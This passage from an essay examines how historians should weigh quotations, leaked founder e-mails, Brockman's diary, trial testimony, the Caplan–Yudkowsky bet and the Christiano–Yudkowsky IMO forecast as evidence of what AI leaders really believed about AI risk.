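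The quotation about life-critical cases was therefore a fair report of one thing he believed, but it was unfair wherever it appeared without the preference it was an exception to. None of his remarks could settle the main claim in the Axios article, which was about what Anthropic's employees think and depends on unnamed people who described internal discussions. Mills also cited a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", which she identified only as a product vision slide that had come out in litigation. The phrase sounds like a joke, and without knowing who wrote it and what the speaker said while showing it, we can't count it as evidence of Amodei's views.

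AFP's story is also a small example of collapse over time, because it presents remarks from 2024, February 2026 and November 2026 within a few paragraphs of each other, as parts of a single dispute. Amodei may well have held the same opinions throughout, but he made the earlier remarks before anyone had asked him about surrendering free will.

### When "out of context" is an excuse

People who regret a remark often say that someone took it out of context. Every quotation takes words out of their context, so the complaint is a fair criticism only if the missing words would change what a reasonable reader concludes.

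A complaint about missing context is, by itself, weak evidence that a quotation was unfair. Suppose 30% of embarrassing quotations are unfair, and that 90% of people quoted unfairly complain about context, as do 60% of those quoted fairly. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a complaint raises the chance that the quotation was unfair from 30% to only 39%. It is stronger evidence if the person can point to specific missing words that reverse or limit the meaning. If 60% of people quoted unfairly can do this, compared with 10% of those quoted fairly, who have to exaggerate how much the words matter, the ratio is 6 and the chance rises to 72%. Readers can also look up the missing words and judge for themselves.

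Restoring the text around a quotation sometimes makes things worse for the author. If Altman had told Senator Blumenthal that the quoted sentence needed its context, Blumenthal could have read out the next few lines, which describe machines that kill everybody because they don't care about people.

Restoring the context can also excuse one part of a statement but not another. Yudkowsky can fairly object to a headline that leaves out the ban and the defiant government, but not to readers concluding that he would risk a war, because the sentences surrounding the air strike make that clearer. When an author complains about a quotation, the historian should ask which conclusion the author is rejecting, since critics may have drawn several and the author may be rejecting only the most extreme.

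Some speakers expect to be quoted without their caveats. On the same 2024 podcast, Fridman asked Amodei when very powerful AI would arrive. Amodei said he was "not at all confident", and predicted that if he named 2026 or 2027, people would crop out the caveat and repeat the date for two years. He then said that a straight-line extrapolation led to 2026 or 2027, but that he didn't fully believe in the straight line, thought a mild delay was most likely, and could still imagine very powerful AI not arriving for a hundred years. Readers who saw only the dates would think his forecast was earlier than it was.

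A warning like that doesn't fully excuse the speaker. The head of an AI company knows that the dates he predicts affect investors and governments, and he can put the condition in the same sentence as the date, where it is harder to remove. Amodei did so once, saying "if you believe the straight line extrapolation, we'll get there in 2026 or 2027". Someone who quotes only the second half has to cut the sentence in the middle, and so is more to blame than someone who missed a caveat two minutes earlier.

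People who wrote old forum posts had less reason to take such care. Dana couldn't have known in 2016 that a newspaper would want her comment, and she didn't need to explain the paperclip example to people who already knew it. If she now says the quotation is out of context, she should still be able to point to the "if" in her sentence or to the thread above it. If the thread has disappeared, nobody can check her claim. The comment should then count for less as evidence against her, but it shouldn't count as evidence that she was joking.

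## Checking public writing against other records

If the thread around Dana's comment has disappeared, a historian can still look for her e-mails, her later account of what she meant, any bets she made and what she did with her savings. We have an unusual number of such records for the founders of OpenAI. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued the organisation in 2024, and the two sides have since published many of the founders' private messages.

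### The founders' e-mails

Musk v. OpenAI was about whether Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had turned a charity into a business. The lawyers mostly wanted messages about money and control, but some of what they found bears on how dangerous the founders thought AI was.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought somebody other than Google should do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The e-mail fits the warning he had published on his blog three months earlier, because few people would consider stopping something they thought was harmless. But he gave no probability, so we can't tell from the e-mail whether he thought catastrophe was likely or only possible.

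The e-mail changes how we should read Altman's quip at the Airbnb conference that June. He had already suggested an AI lab to Musk, and on 24 June he sent Musk a plan for one, so he may have been joking about his own plans as well as other people's start-ups.

People also use private messages to persuade. Musk was rich and worried about Google, and Altman wanted his help. An e-mail that began with the danger and ended with a way to beat Google was a good pitch, and someone who cared little about the danger could have written much the same thing. In the June plan, Altman said safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back an open letter about regulating AI until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed. This shows that he was thinking about how a public warning would look, but not that he was pretending, since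 people time sincere statements carefully too.

OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015 was mostly about the benefits of AI and mentioned the possible damage only briefly. Three days earlier, Musk had told Altman that the press would mostly quote the opening paragraphs and that the whole point of the release was to attract talented people. Many AI researchers at the time thought talk of extinction was silly, so its absence from the announcement is poor evidence that the founders weren't worried about extinction.

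The private and public versions differed more on openness. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would encourage its researchers to publish. About three weeks later, after a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could be dangerous, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". The difference didn't stay secret for long. By March 2016 Brockman was proposing to tell a fact-checker at Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and in 2018 OpenAI said in its charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing.

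Musk replied "Yup" five minutes after Sutskever's message. He may have agreed with every sentence or only skimmed it, so it would be rash to attribute Sutskever's whole argument to Musk.

Private estimates can be as imprecise as public ones. In December 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the chance of OpenAI being relevant compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%." He was trying to shock them into raising billions of dollars a year, and ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong. Like the "0%" in "Death with Dignity", this was a small number rounded down for effect. It was also conditional on no dramatic change, and OpenAI later raised billions, so its success doesn't show that he was wrong.

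The frankest message in the collection is one Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, during the four men's negotiations over a company that would replace or join the non-profit. They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with him for almost two years and had far more private contact with him than any historian will, but they still didn't know. They also admitted that they had not told the full truth during the negotiation, which is a reason to be careful with their earlier messages.

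### Brockman's diary

Someone who doesn't expect others to read his diary has nobody to persuade when he writes in it. Brockman's private notes were some of the most damaging evidence in the case. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from September 2017 in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The entry is good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but he could also have feared AI.

Fortune also quotes a line Brockman wrote that November as "[He] cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", followed by the remark that if they were setting up a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company that also has a public purpose.) OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives a longer extract, in which the line has no subject and the next sentence is "don't wanna say that we're committed". Brockman was almost certainly writing about himself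 and his colleagues, so the bracketed "He" gives the sentence the wrong subject.

In context, Brockman seems to have been working out what they could honestly tell Musk, which is less damning than the excerpt suggests. The context doesn't soften another line, in which he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI chose these extracts while defending itself, and one of them has a gap in the middle. It did mark which lines were Brockman's notes of what Musk had said, which a reader could otherwise easily mistake for Brockman's own opinions.

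The danger from AI hardly comes up in the published diary entries. It does appear in notes of a September 2017 call, in which Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission might be to "minimize ex [existential] risk by building friendly AGI". But he was proposing wording for a mission, and a little earlier in the call Musk had said that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

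Brockman raised both safety and reputation in an e-mail to Musk in January 2018. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said that keeping it would take more work on safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Either fear of AI or an awareness that a reputation for safety attracts staff and donors could have led him to write this, and he probably had both.

### Testimony under oath

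Lying on the witness stand is riskier than lying in an e-mail, because perjury is a crime. But the trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and witnesses were describing what they had thought more than ten years earlier. The main witnesses also had a great deal at stake.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the court he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had said that the meeting was about AI safety. A note made by someone else in the room would be better evidence of that than Musk's sworn testimony. We don't need the meeting to show that he was worried, however, because in October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed, he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat.

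Altman testified that OpenAI's founders started it partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, according to Euronews (2026). The e-mails broadly support him but complicate his account. In his first message to Musk, the rival to beat was Google. In the June plan, a foundation would own the technology, and only five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when the right use wasn't obvious. The objection to one person having absolute control is clearest in the September 2017 letter, where that person was Musk.

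Sutskever confirmed in court that he wrote a 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Fortune, 2026). After writing it, he tried to save the company by signing a letter supporting Altman's return. The memo is a reason to look for supporting evidence before relying on Altman's word, but it can't show that any particular answer was false.

The court heard little about how likely the founders had thought a catastrophe was. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, insisted the risk of extinction was real, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers answered, "I believe you may believe that," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. TechRadar reports she told him to stick to the issue at trial.

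In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk called this "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Molo correctly told the Daily Journal that there had been no finding on whether OpenAI betrayed a charitable trust, so neither side can cite the verdict as proof of whether the founders meant what they said about their mission.

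### What authors remember

Even honest people may misremember what they used to think. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, without warning, they asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. Their paper *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975) reports that the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened and, to a lesser extent, lower ones to events they believed had not. Of those asked within two weeks, 67% remembered their forecasts as better than they had been, compared with 84% of those asked after three to six months.

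Later research supports the finding. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies of hindsight and found a modest but consistent effect, averaging about 0.39 standard deviations. In 2021 Chen, Feldman and colleagues repeated a related Fischhoff experiment with 890 people and found the effect again, although they asked people what they would have predicted rather than asking them to recall actual predictions.

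Experts also misremember their own forecasts. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists how likely it was that the Soviet Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them to recall their answers after the Soviet Union collapsed, the figures they gave were on average 31 percentage points too high. If Dana wrote in 2016 that there was a 20% chance of AI passing some test within ten years, and it did, she might now sincerely say she had put the chance at about 50%. People would most want to ask her about forecasts like this one, and her memory of them would be the least reliable.

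A clarification made the same week deserves more weight than one made fifteen years later, partly because the author still remembers writing the text and doesn't yet know how events will turn out. Other people in the conversation can also object if the explanation is wrong, as they could when Bensinger explained "Death with Dignity". By the time Yudkowsky added his note to his 2007 essay, he had spent years arguing with people who he thought had misread it.

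People's motives for explaining an old post also change over time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shocking post was a joke. If half of all jokers would say so within a week, compared with 5% of people who were serious, then saying "I was joking" that week raises the chance to 81%. If the writer's job is at risk fifteen years later, perhaps 80% of jokers and 40% of serious writers would say it, and the chance rises only to 46%.

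A clarification published soon after a post can still be self-serving, particularly if the post caused an outcry within hours. A late clarification can be convincing if it contains something we can check, or if the author admits to a worse motive than anyone had suspected.

### Betting on the end of the world

A dated bet is recorded at the time, so it doesn't rely on memory, and exaggerating may cost the bettor money. But someone who expects the world to end has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards. A sceptic could also offer odds of a million to one against human extinction without risk, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened.

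The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this problem in a bet they made in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky joked that he hoped to use Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world.

The arrangement works like a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if everyone is dead. Doubling over 13 years amounts to about 5.5% annual interest above inflation. If he could earn 2% above inflation on the $100, it would grow to $129 by 2030, so he would expect to come out ahead only if he put the chance of having to repay the $200 below 65%, which would imply a credence of more than 35% that AI ends the world by then. But a person with credit card debt might borrow at 5.5% with no fear of AI. With only $100 involved, either man might also have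 accepted slightly bad terms for fun or to make his opinion public.

The bet is some evidence that Yudkowsky took the possibility of an early catastrophe seriously, but we can't infer his credence from it. We would also have learned little if he had refused, because someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, but puts only a 20% chance on it happening before 2030, should expect to lose this bet.

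### The Mathematical Olympiad

For most purposes, a recorded forecast is more useful than a bet on extinction, because people will be alive to check the result. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano were arguing about whether AI progress would be smooth or come in sudden jumps. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would have that ability by the end of 2025.

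In February 2022 Christiano published the two forecasts in "IMO challenge bet with Eliezer", which gave both of them a last chance to change their numbers. He had already revised his own a good deal after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. They bet no money, but if an AI reached gold, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had.

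In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky's and Christiano's general views equally likely to be right should then have favoured Yudkowsky's by about two to one. If no AI had reached gold, they should have favoured Christiano's by only about 1.1 to one, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

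The written terms show that Christiano thought the gold medal very unlikely, while Yudkowsky committed only to a probability of at least 16%. This is easy to misremember as Yudkowsky predicting the medal and Christiano denying it. Without that record, both men might now remember their positions as further apart, or closer together, than they were.

The exact terms of a forecast can also affect whether it counts as correct. Christiano put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, and he specified in advance how to identify that problem. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which the system failed to solve.

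### Warnings that serve the speaker

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay saying he was afraid of AI, which he called "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Companies engage in regulatory capture when they shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

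The charge has some basis. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and OpenAI's founders privately described the moral high ground as a tool. Amodei answered about a week later that Anthropic had supported a California safety law that exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million. That is a good reply to the claim that the law would crush start-ups, but it doesn't show whether Clark was afraid.

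Clark could believe everything he wrote even if Sacks is right that fear of AI helps Anthropic. That belief may even have led to the commercial interest, since people who think AI will be dangerous have a reason to found a company they hope will build it more carefully. Sacks's charge can't explain warnings from people with no AI product to sell, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, although MIRI does depend on donors who share its fears. Sacks also had interests, as an investor and as a member of an administration that opposed state regulation of AI.

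A subtler version of the charge is that commercial interest changes what people sincerely believe. Someone whose company depends on being seen as the responsible one may find it easy to believe that its rivals are reckless. The historian can then report the belief as sincere, but should give it less weight as evidence about AI.

Savitt made an argument of this kind against Musk. According to Axios, he didn't dispute that AGI was dangerous, but implied that Musk worried more about safety when someone else was in control. OpenAI (2024) dates the start of xAI, Musk's own AI company, to March 2023. That same month, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. These actions fit a rival who wanted time to catch up, but they also fit someone who feared AI and trusted only himself with it. xAI's first model, released that November,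 was weaker than GPT-4, so it didn't break the letter's terms.

It is also hard to infer how strongly people believe something from what they won't pay for. In a diary entry about raising money, Brockman noted that Musk would not give up on Mars, then recorded the question of why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything. Musk may not have believed this, or he may have believed it and thought OpenAI would waste his money, which is close to what he told the founders a year later.

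To tell sincere warnings from strategic ones, we need evidence that sincere people are much more likely to produce than insincere people. A public essay is weak evidence by this measure. If 90% of sincere founders and 75% of insincere ones would publish a warning, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Giving up a large contract for a stated safety reason is much stronger evidence. If 20% of sincere founders and 4% of insincere ones would do it, the ratio is 5, even though most sincere founders wouldn't do it.

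A warning is also better evidence of belief if the speaker gave it before having anything to gain. For this reason, Musk's remarks at MIT are stronger evidence than his testimony. Altman's blog post of February 2015 is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if he had written it years earlier, because he was proposing an AI lab by May.

What people say to those they have no reason to impress is also evidence of what they believe. Musk testified that he used to talk about AI safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother called it "a buzzkill". If his brother remembers it the same way, that is better evidence of sincerity than a speech to investors. A message telling colleagues to play up a danger the writer didn't believe in would come close to proving insincerity. The OpenAI founders' published e-mails contain nothing like that, but lawyers looking for evidence about a charity's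 money chose most of them, so such a message could have been left out.

A historian can also check whether a speaker's position changed when their interests did. In May 2023 Altman told senators that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later, when OpenAI was much larger and the White House was hostile to regulation, he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the danger, about governments, or only about what was good for OpenAI. His private messages from between the two hearings would be the best place to look for the reason.
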